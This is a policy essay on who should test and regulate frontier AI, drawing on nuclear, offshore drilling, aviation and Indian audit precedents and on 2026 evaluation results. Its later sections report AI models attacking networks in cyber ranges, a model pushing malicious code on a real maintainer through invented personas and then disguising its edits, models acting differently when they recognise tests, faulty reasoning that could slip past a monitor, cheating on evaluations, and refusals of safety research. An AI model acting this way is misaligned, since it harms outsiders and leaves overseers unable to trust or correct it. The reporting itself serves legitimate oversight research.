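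Technical staff may end up making the decision, though hardly anyone proposes that they should. Suppose ministers will accept no more than one additional successful attack on a water plant every hundred years. The institute's staff estimate that 500 people a year would try to use Harrow's model for such an attack, and that each attempt would have between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. That range implies anything from one successful attack every 200 years, which is within the ministers' limit, to one every two years, which is far above it. Whoever picks a figure from the range therefore decides whether Harrow can release its model.

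*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* accepts that risk estimates are not yet reliable enough to be the only basis for such decisions. It recommends using limits on risk to help set limits on capability, such as Harrow's two successful attacks in ten, which testers can measure directly. This makes the regulator's job easier, but working out the capability limit from the risk limit involves the same uncertainty. A law could at least require the institute to publish the whole range of estimates and the minister to state which end of it the limit relies on. This would prevent the minister from blaming the institute for a political choice and the institute from making that choice itself by quietly picking a number.

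### How the British and American mandates changed

A government can easily change an institute's job when no statute defines that job, as the renamings of 2025 show. On 14 February 2025, the British technology department announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle explained the change to Parliament in a written statement ten days later, but Parliament had no vote on it.

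Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the new name "better reflects" the team's essential remit and the priorities it had always had. These were serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute did not focus on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias, which the department handled elsewhere. He also announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office.

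The word "always" is hard to reconcile with the institute's launch. Markson reported that in November 2023 the government said the institute would explore "all the risks", and named bias and misinformation as examples. After February 2025, anyone who had expected the institute to help write a standard on bias had to seek that help from another body. But the narrowing had limits, since Kyle's statement also covered dangers from the models themselves.

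Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, welcomed the possibility that the safety institute would examine military uses of AI. But she warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could clear systems before they were ready. She wanted evaluations insulated from partnerships with industry, whereas Kyle had called the safety institute's partnerships with developers one of its strengths.

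In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Officials said the new name reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* described the change as a move away from safety and towards "explosive growth". Representative Obernolte said the centre had kept many of the institute's functions.

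Supporters of the centre still disagree about its main job. At a House hearing in January 2026, Obernolte called its evaluations essential for equipping regulators. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wanted it to concentrate on standards, which he considered NIST's strength. Without a statute, the administration can change the balance between evaluations and standards at any time.

It can also change who directs the centre. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. By then the centre had its third name, because the president had ordered agencies on 29 September to write "Super Intelligence" instead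 of "Artificial Intelligence".

The same order changed the wording of websites and reports at once, but it could not change the definition of artificial intelligence in existing laws. Only Congress can do that, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains, so the order could only ask Kratsios to draft a proposal within 60 days. If Congress had written the centre's duties into law, a president would also have needed Congress to remove any of them.

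The drawback of that protection is that a statute fixes whatever remit is favoured when it passes. H.R. 9363 would write the current focus on security into law, so a later government that wanted the centre to set standards on bias or mental health might have to ask Congress first.

### Should the body that measures also write the standard?

If politicians set the limit on risk, the institute could still write the technical part of the standard, because its staff would know which requirements they can measure. A committee that had never run Harrow's trial might choose forty hours because it sounds demanding, while a tester might know that most successful attacks come in the first ten hours. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the US car safety agency crashes cars, publishes the results and also sets national standards.

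Testers who also write the standards may defend their own work. If Harrow's model passes the institute's trial and then helps somebody poison a reservoir, the institute will be tempted to blame unusual circumstances instead of the trial. Developers may also share less if they expect each finding to become next year's requirement. A separate drafting body would have less to defend, but it would learn of the institute's findings later and might misread them.

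To help decide who should write the technical standards, the institute and an outside standards body could each write a method for testing the same safeguards. Independent teams would then apply both methods to the same ten models without knowing who wrote which. A good method should give different teams the same result and predict which safeguards attackers break in the following year. If the institute's method did clearly better on both, that would be a strong reason to let the institute write the standards. If the two methods did equally well, the government could separate standard-writing from the institute's other work without losing much.

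To learn whether an institute corrects its own mistakes, which the comparison would not show, an auditor could record how long each author takes to amend a standard after evidence shows that it is failing. The AI Office will provide an early case, because it chairs the taskforce that interprets the European code and can also test models itself. If it finds that a model that complied with the code is dangerous, it will be useful to watch how quickly the Office asks for changes.

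## What other industries show about combining or delegating safety functions

Governments have combined, split and delegated safety work in nuclear power, offshore drilling, aviation and pollution control. Official inquiries and scholars have studied several of the results. Only the pollution case, from India, includes a controlled experiment. In the others, restructuring usually came with new rules, new managers and a public scandal, so nobody can say exactly how much the restructuring itself mattered.

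### How a regulator comes to serve its industry

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator puts an industry's interests ahead of the public's. It does not require bribery. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often get the regulation they want because they care about it more than anyone else does. If a safety rule would cost Harrow $100 million a year and save each of 60 million people less than two dollars, Harrow will send lawyers to every meeting, but few of those people will attend.

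Regulators also depend on companies for information, and their staff may hope to work for those companies. Both problems are likely to be worse in AI, where a few developers know the most about the technology and employ most of the experts.

A scientific institute can be captured too. If it can examine Harrow's models only with Harrow's agreement, it has a reason to soften its criticism so that Harrow will send the next one. This pressure remains, and may grow, if the institute loses its power to fine companies, because it then has no other way to get the model.

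### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress told the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also ran the nuclear weapons programme, to encourage private nuclear power and protect the public from it. Walker (2000), the historian of the agency that later took over the AEC's regulatory work, calls these three functions "in many respects inseparable and incompatible" in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946*.

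In January 1956 a group of electricity companies applied to the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to build a fast breeder, an advanced type of reactor, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside advisers reported that they had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, had already agreed to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The AEC refused to give the advisers' report to Michigan's governor, and in August the commissioners granted a conditional permit by three votes to one. One of the three explained that waiting for reasonable assurance of safety "might delay a very important program". Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, although nobody was hurt.

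After the permit dispute, congressional staff considered splitting the AEC but advised against it, mainly because qualified people would be hard to recruit for purely regulatory work. Supporters of a single AI body make much the same argument today. Instead of splitting the AEC, Congress gave the advisory committee a basis in law, made its reports on licence applications public and required a hearing on every reactor. The AEC later tried separating its regulators internally, giving regulation its own director in 1961 and moving the regulators to a different site in 1963.

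These measures did not change the AEC's priorities. In the late 1960s it moved money from safety research on existing reactors to fast breeders. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested an emergency cooling system on a model of a reactor core. About 90% of the cooling water escaped through a break in the system without reaching the core. The model core was nine inches long and a real one was 144, so the test did not prove that real systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. It was under pressure to license reactors faster, and it was asking President Nixon to back the fast breeder.

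In October 1974, President Ford signed the law that broke up the AEC, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). A separate agency took over the development of nuclear energy.

Separation did not immediately produce a regulator that put safety first. In March 1979 about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not given "primary consideration to overall safety issues". As late as 1996, the Project on Government Oversight, a campaign group, argued in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* that the industry had captured the NRC, and complained of decades of delay in fixing known safety flaws.

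The NRC had also failed to learn from similar malfunctions at other plants before Three Mile Island. According to Walker, nobody had put the reports together or passed on the lesson. After the accident, the NRC set up an office to analyse such reports. An AI law that made developers report incidents would also need to fund staff to read the reports.

Safety work at the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) suffered because the agency also promoted reactors. This is a good argument for keeping a safety institute away from officials whose main job is to make the AI industry grow. Britain's institute is in the technology department and America's is in the Commerce Department, so both are exposed to this conflict. The AEC's history is a much weaker argument against having one body test and enforce, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress created to fix the AEC's conflict, has both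 its own research office and the power to penalise companies.

The comparison with AI is fairly good on two points, because in 1956 experts were scarce and nobody had accident statistics for commercial reactors. It is weaker on timing, because the AEC could let a company build a reactor and could settle some of the safety questions during construction, before anyone loaded fuel. But Harrow's model could already attack a water plant while its engineers were still testing it.

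### Offshore drilling

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased the American seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from them and regulated their safety. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that MMS employees had accepted gifts from energy companies, steered contracts to favoured clients and had sex with employees of firms they regulated, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies* (2026). In April 2010 an explosion on BP's Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and started the largest offshore oil spill in American history.

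In the comment piece *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster*, law professor Honigsberg (2011) writes that the MMS had issued deepwater drilling permits in breach of its own regulations, granted hundreds of exemptions and let companies draft rules that suited them. The agency he describes was failing in several ways at once. Dividing its missions could remove the conflict between revenue and safety, but would not by itself stop an inspector from accepting gifts.

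Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the Minerals Management Service split up a month after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion. By late 2011 one bureau handled leasing, another enforced safety and environmental rules, and a separate office collected the revenue.

The Trump administration has now largely reversed this. On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order that merged the leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration, as Stevenson (2026) reported in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*. The department says the merger will reduce duplication and leave all safety requirements in force. The offshore industry's trade association argues that two agencies applying the same statute can cause inconsistencies and delays, according to Rigzone's *DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM*. These are real drawbacks of separation, and an AI developer dealing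 with both an institute and a regulator would probably complain of them too.

Environmental groups fear a return to the old MMS. The merger comes as the government tries to expand drilling, under a law that requires 30 lease sales in the Gulf over the coming decades (Schuler, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*). In August the new agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, announced he was leaving for Halliburton, an oilfield services company (Patteson, 2026, *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*). His move shows how close a regulator and its industry can be, though it is not evidence of favouritism. It is too early to know whether the merger has made drilling less safe.

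Like the AEC, the MMS supports the case for separating safety from promotion, which any of the four institutional models for AI could do. The two cases also suggest that a separation lasts longer when it is made by statute. The NRC, which Congress created by law when it split the AEC, survived attempts to dismantle it in the early 1980s. An interior secretary split the MMS by order, and a later secretary undid most of that split by order less than fifteen years afterwards.

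Offshore drilling differs from AI in that the government owns the seabed. A company cannot drill without a lease, so officials always know who is drilling and where. An AI company needs no lease to train a model, and the government may not know that the model exists.

### Learning from mistakes without punishing them

In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules and penalises breaches. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents. It publishes the probable cause of each accident and recommends changes, but it cannot fine an airline or change a rule. The transportation secretary must answer each recommendation addressed to the department within 90 days. The law bars the use of NTSB reports in lawsuits for damages.

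Congress first put the NTSB inside the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, and made it fully independent in 1975. Independence matters because investigators may find that the regulator was partly to blame. An AI regulator that had approved Harrow's model would be badly placed to investigate its later behavior.

The NTSB is the best precedent for an institute that stays separate from the regulator. It also shows supporters of a purely scientific institute that a body can have the power to demand evidence without the power to punish. H.R. 9363 would give the Commerce Department's AI centre neither power. A legislature could let an institute compel Harrow to hand over its logs and leave any penalty to somebody else.

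However, accident investigators need accidents to study, and a crashed aircraft leaves wreckage and flight recorders. The NTSB can also draw on a manufacturer's engineers without losing control of the inquiry, partly because its own staff have investigated many similar crashes. An AI board would start with few cases and might depend heavily on the developer to explain what its model had done.

Aviation also has a confidential reporting system for mistakes that did not end in an accident. It began after a 1974 airline crash exposed how badly the industry shared information, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *NASA ASRS Reports*. Six weeks before the crash, another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach, but only that airline's pilots received the warning.

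The FAA wanted pilots to report such near misses, but pilots had good reason not to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. So NASA, the space agency, which has no power over pilots, collects the reports. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) invites pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else to send them. The protection works in four steps:

1. A pilot who has, for example, flown at the wrong altitude sends NASA a report. The form includes a strip with the pilot's name and contact details.
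2. NASA may call the pilot with questions. It then removes the identifying details and posts the strip back, keeping no copy.
3. NASA analyses the reports and publishes what it learns for the FAA and the industry. A regulation stops the FAA from using the reports themselves for enforcement, as FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D* explains.
4. If the FAA discovers the mistake in some other way, it can still open a case. The pilot can then produce the strip, which AOPA's *Safety reports by drone pilots encouraged* describes as the only proof linking the report to the pilot, and ask the FAA to waive the penalty.

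The waiver applies only if the pilot filed the report within 10 days and the violation was inadvertent. Reports that involve crimes or accidents lose their anonymity, according to AOPA's *Legal Briefing*. The FAA can record the violation even if it imposes no penalty.

NASA's system therefore protects the person who reports a danger but still lets the FAA address it. If fifty pilots say that a runway sign is confusing, the FAA can replace the sign. This protection is narrower than the ban on regulatory use in H.R. 9363, which could stop officials from acting on what a developer told them.

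NASA's scheme supports giving an AI institute the role of a trusted third party, provided that another body can enforce the rules. But its anonymity would be hard to copy for companies. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands. If the institute told a regulator that "a developer" had found its unreleased model attacking simulated water plants, officials could guess which of five or six developers it was.

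A pilot who reports a mistake also has little to lose and may avoid a suspension. A waived fine would help Harrow less, because the company is more worried about a delayed release. The protection would suit Harrow's engineers better than the company, since they would mainly want assurance that nobody would trace the report to them. Even then, managers of a small team might work out who had sent it.

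Another problem is that AI models change faster than aircraft. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a lesson NASA publishes next year will still be useful. A report about one version of Harrow's model could be out of date before the institute had analysed it, although a lesson about how the company supervised the model would last longer.

### Boeing employees and the 737 MAX

The FAA delegates some of the work of checking new airliners to their manufacturers, under a programme that Congress required, as Good Morning America explains. Some Boeing employees act as "authorized representatives". Boeing pays them, but they check on the FAA's behalf whether the company's designs meet the rules.

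Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor gave a faulty reading. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found that the authorized representatives had inherent conflicts of interest and that Boeing had concealed crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots. Its final report, written by the committee's Democratic majority staff, also blamed production pressure at Boeing, mistaken engineering assumptions and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said the problem was that the aircraft had been "compliant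 and not safe".

An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary defended delegation and warned that radical changes could undermine the collaboration and expertise behind aviation's "remarkable level of safety", according to FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. The two committees were partly answering different questions. Flying had become much safer during decades of delegation, but delegation had also failed badly on the 737 MAX. In December 2020, Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of the representatives but kept the system.

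The Boeing case is a warning for supporters of private verifiers, although Boeing's arrangement was weaker than the one they propose. Tallis would be an outside firm with other clients, whereas an authorized representative depended on Boeing for a salary and a career. The case more closely resembles rules that let AI developers test their own models, as the EU's code of practice largely does. In either system, a government that delegates because it has too few experts will also struggle to supervise the people it delegates to.

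Aviation's defenders could point to millions of safe flights, but frontier AI has no comparable record. The FAA also had almost five years to certify the 737 MAX, and could ground every plane after the second crash. Harrow might change its model several times in a year, and if it had published the model for download, no regulator could recall all the copies.

### The auditors of Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, much as Harrow would choose and pay Tallis. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different arrangement, which the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator.

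The old system had several safeguards on paper. The regulator certified auditors, had to recertify them every two years and could strike them off for false reports. No audit firm could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row. Yet factories paid about $480 on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile factory cost about $800. Some auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

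The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for the new arrangement, which changed four things at once:

| | Ordinary audits | Experimental audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The factory, at a price it negotiates | A central fund, at a fixed fee of about $900 |
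| Who checks the auditor | Hardly anyone | Independent engineers repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, about $700 to $1,050 per audit, depending on accuracy |

To measure the auditors' honesty, the researchers sent engineers to repeat readings in both groups. At the ordinary factories, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often by writing down a figure just below it. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported that 93% of factories complied, but the engineers found that 59% were over the limit.

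Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, which measures the change against the normal spread of readings. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and limiting the influence of the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

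The regulator's approach to enforcement explains this pattern. It threatened to close a factory or cut off its electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits deterred only the factories that expected a serious penalty. Private verification of AI would probably have the same weakness if no official could order problems to be fixed.

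The researchers cannot say how much each of the four changes contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but that comparison was not randomised. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without checks, an auditor could just pocket the higher pay, and checks would be less effective if factories could still hire the most lenient firm.

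The Gujarat experiment therefore supports private verification only if officials choose, pay and check the verifiers. It is evidence against relying on licensing, because the auditors already risked losing their licences. The FRONTIER Act has conflict-of-interest rules but would still let the developer choose and pay its verifier. Duflo and colleagues put the cost of their reform at roughly $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive.

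The design would be difficult to apply to AI because there are so few firms. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year. If only two firms could test a frontier model, Harrow would have a good idea which one was coming. A 20% sample of five developers would be a single company.

Checking would also be harder, because two skilled teams attacking the same safeguards may use different methods and get different results, whereas two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings. But it would be easier to check the same thing the auditor tested. The Gujarat engineers typically arrived ten days after the auditor, by which time a factory's pollution could have changed. Harrow could be required to keep an exact copy of the version Tallis tested, so that it could be checked however quickly the product changes.

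### What the cases can and cannot settle

The American cases justify a strong presumption against making the same officials responsible for both an industry's growth and its safety. The AEC and the MMS oversaw different industries and failed in different decades, but at both agencies a conflict between missions was visible years before Congress or a cabinet secretary acted. The Gujarat experiment is good evidence that auditors behave differently depending on who hires them, who pays them and who checks their work. A legislature could act on both findings before choosing among the four models.

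None of the cases is a direct comparison between one body that tests and enforces and a separate institute and regulator doing the same work. The NRC does both jobs and the NTSB does only one, but they deal with different technologies and nobody assigned the structures at random. Inquiries also tend to follow disasters, so an agency that combined two functions for forty years without trouble would attract far less study. A list of famous failures may therefore make combined bodies and delegation look worse than they are.

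The cases also cannot show whether AI developers would tell an institute more than they would tell a regulator. Developers' reporting records will be better evidence on that than anything from aviation.

Governments could test whether verifiers report more problems when the government assigns them than when clients choose them. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. Officials could, with a developer's help, plant a known weakness in copies of a model and give the copies to several verifiers, some chosen by a client and others assigned by the government. If the assigned verifiers reported many more of the planted weaknesses, legislators would have direct evidence for changing who hires verifiers, without waiting for an accident. With only a few verifiers, officials would need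 to repeat the exercise many times before trusting the result.

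## Can model tests support a decision that a system is safe?

An evaluation records how a model responded to what particular testers tried under particular conditions, but assurance requires a justified claim about what the model will do in the world. Suppose five skilled people from the institute attack the safeguards on Harrow's repaired model for forty hours and fail to get past them. The regulator cannot tell from this result alone whether anyone among millions of users will get past them in the next year.

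To conclude from the institute's tests that the system is safe, the regulator has to assume that Harrow will release the version the institute tested, that real attackers are no more skilled or patient than the testers, and that the model did not behave differently because it was being tested. Any of these assumptions could be false even if the testers made no mistakes.

### What a safety case adds

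A safety case puts such assumptions in writing, where others can challenge them. In 2024 AISI, the British institute, described a safety case as "a structured argument that an AI system is safe" in the particular setting where a developer trains or deploys it. The developer starts with a broad claim, breaks it into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. AISI has published a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out cyberattacks, and an example case that relies on safeguards against misuse.

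Harrow might try to support any of three claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot take over a water plant | It fails every simulated attack | A newer version, or more computing power per attempt, succeeds |
| The safeguards stop users from getting that help | Testers fail to break them in forty hours | Somebody finds a new way around them |
| Harrow would notice an attack and stop it in time | Staff catch the attackers in unannounced drills | A thief runs a stolen copy of the model elsewhere |

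Harrow's engineers have already watched the model succeed, so the company cannot make the first claim. Its case has to rest on the safeguards and the monitoring, and both would fail if someone stole the model's weights. The regulator can see from this argument that it should inspect Harrow's security, which it could not have learned from any score on a simulated plant.

Developers already write safety cases. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its model Mythos Preview, sets out a threat model and a method of assessment, then evidence from training, earlier models and actual use. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview seemed to be its best-aligned release so far, but that it sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles to a task. Three months later, a different Mythos model took such actions in a government test. Developers cannot simply reuse one model's safety case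 for the next model.

The developer is the natural choice to write the argument that a system is safe because it knows the most about the model, but it also gains the most from a favourable conclusion. Someone outside the company therefore has to look for flaws in the argument, and tests are one of the main ways to do that.

### What the British cyber ranges showed in 2026

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that testers ask a model to attack. In 2026 models completed three of AISI's ranges for the first time:

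| | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Small, weakly defended company network | Industrial control system | Small, hardened company network |
| Result published | April | May | December |
| Model | Mythos Preview | Newer version of Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Successful runs | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 11 of 11 completed runs, and 12 of 12 |
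| Human defenders | None | None | None |

The Last Ones is a 32-step attack that AISI thought would take human experts about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the steps on average, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. At a success rate of 30%, a tester who ran the attack three times would have had about a one in three chance of seeing only failures. Mythos Preview's performance was also still improving when it reached the tester's limit of 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, so some of its failures may have been due to that limit.

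In April the model failed at Cooling Tower, the range most like Harrow's water plant, because it got stuck in the office network before reaching the industrial equipment. The Decoder reported that by May a newer version had completed the range in three of ten attempts. A developer that had used the April result to argue that its model could not attack a plant would have had to withdraw the argument within weeks.

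AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a cyberattack test, with the American security company SpecterOps, and deliberately planted no route through it. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that reviewers from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found no complete route. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test (Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra solved it, with a median run taking 15.4 hours and costing $168. Its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

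Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes several conditions that favoured the attacker. OpenAI's safeguards were off. Automated protection ran on the machines, but nobody was watching for intruders. One important Windows defence was disabled for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A router error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no login details. But the models had no internet access, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*.

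### What a regulator could conclude from Zero Energy

A regulator could reasonably conclude that both models, without their safeguards, can get through a small, well-protected network on their own if they start with access to its internal systems and nobody is defending it. All 23 completed runs succeeded, which is unlikely to be luck.

The regulator could not conclude that either model would break in from outside or evade an alert security team. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He still thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British organisations unaided. To make that judgement, he needed to know how badly some British networks are defended as well as how the models had performed.

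GPT-5.6 Sol's failure also does not show that the model is safe. In July it had taken unauthorised actions against real targets during another AISI test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier report by the AI security company Irregular, found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". Irregular's targets were different from AISI's and may have been harder, so both results can be right. But a regulator would have been wrong to read Irregular's finding as a limit on what the model could do to hardened networks in general.

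A test result has clearer consequences if someone has written down beforehand what it would mean. OpenAI rates a model's cyber abilities as "Critical" if, for example, the model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. In August the company said it could not rule out that level for its forthcoming Astra model, and it now rates both Astra models Critical. A regulator could attach duties to such a level, such as providing evidence that the released version's safeguards hold and that thieves could not steal the weights.

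The result was also useful to network owners. They could start preparing for similar abilities in open-weight models, which anyone can download, without waiting for a decision on whether OpenAI's safeguards are good enough. AISI found in July that two leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so a similar gap would put comparable abilities in open-weight models between March and June 2027. Haigh also expects this during 2027.

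### The test that reached real people

The July 2026 test showed that a tester can itself create danger. During the test, models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* says the actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When somebody challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI said harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

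AISI accepted much of the blame. It had allowed internet access so that the models could download tools, and had not reconsidered this quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. Mistakes in some instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means, though models also misbehaved in runs where the instructions were correct. Nobody was monitoring the runs live, so the activity went on from 25 to 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour.

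Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) stressed that the test's internet access and missing safeguards were deliberate. Those conditions contributed to the attack, but Anthropic's later analysis suggests they don't fully explain it. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when the company replayed the test from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

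*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's own replays, which were entirely simulated. The researchers added more and more information that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, but Mythos 5 kept attacking. It attacked in 3 of 25 runs even when explicitly told not to. When the researchers asked it separately, it often said that attacking would harm a real person. Six of the seven models they tested showed a similar gap between their answers and actions. A regulator should therefore give little weight to a model's answers about how it would behave.

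Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour at once, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. That may be true of this incident, but in a separate incident at Anthropic, one of the company's monitors would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. If Harrow's safety case relied on monitoring, the institute would need to test the monitor as well as the model.

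### What a public tester should owe

AISI now plans to monitor evaluations as they run, require a reason for any internet access and check that each task has a legitimate solution. AISI (2026) says test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". A statute could turn these internal changes into duties and add a duty to tell anyone a test has affected. AISI contacted the users involved and GitHub, which hosts the project. It also said it would ask METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to review the incident. Without a statute, a future director could disclose less about the next incident.

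The Record reports that this incident and similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic have raised questions about liability. If the maintainer had accepted the code and it had damaged thousands of computers, their owners could have blamed AISI for running the test or Anthropic for supplying a model without its usual protections. They might also have argued that AISI should have foreseen the danger, because four days before the first unauthorised action it had published a finding of cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. AISI could have replied that cheating on a task is very different from deceiving strangers.

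Full legal immunity for the institute would leave those owners with nothing. Making individual researchers pay would push them towards tests too limited to reveal much. It would be better for the state to compensate outsiders without making them prove negligence, and then recover some of the money from a developer that had concealed a known problem. Private verifiers should have similar duties and enough insurance to meet them. Anthropic traced four other incidents to evaluations built by one outside partner, in which a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

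As in aviation, an independent body should investigate the institute's accidents. An institute that both tests and enforces would also have the difficulty of deciding whether to penalise a developer for something that happened in the institute's own laboratory.

### When a model recognises the test

Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of part of their investigation because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results. They also found that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 behaved better than earlier models, but thought some of the improvement might come from the model suspecting that it was being tested. If so, it may not behave as well when it believes nobody is checking.

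Bad behaviour is also hard to interpret when the model recognises that it is being tested. A model that correctly concludes that the people in a simulation are not real may do things to them that it would never do to real people. The July incident weakens this excuse, because Mythos 5 had wrongly described real people as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues add that some models say they are in a simulation even in ordinary use. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said the setting is artificial.

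More disclosure may not solve this problem. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six cases of AI governance, from sentencing software in American courts to AISI's tests. The sentencing software is simple enough for a statistician to assess if a court orders its owner to reveal how it works. Rost argues that when a frontier model adjusts its behaviour to a test, an overseer with full access to its weights and training records still cannot tell how it will behave elsewhere. The comparison rests on one person's ratings, and Rost offers its patterns as hypotheses, but it suggests that a power to demand Harrow's documents would not be enough to establish that its model is safe.

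Models may also do poor work on safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested four frontier models as coding assistants in an AI laboratory and found no confirmed sabotage. Two Claude models often refused to take part in the safety research, though testers can at least see a refusal. AISI warned that a sophisticated model might sabotage work only when it was confident of success, which these tests could miss. This matters because testers increasingly use models to check other models. Anthropic, for instance, used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts for signs of further incidents.

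### Showing danger is easier than showing safety

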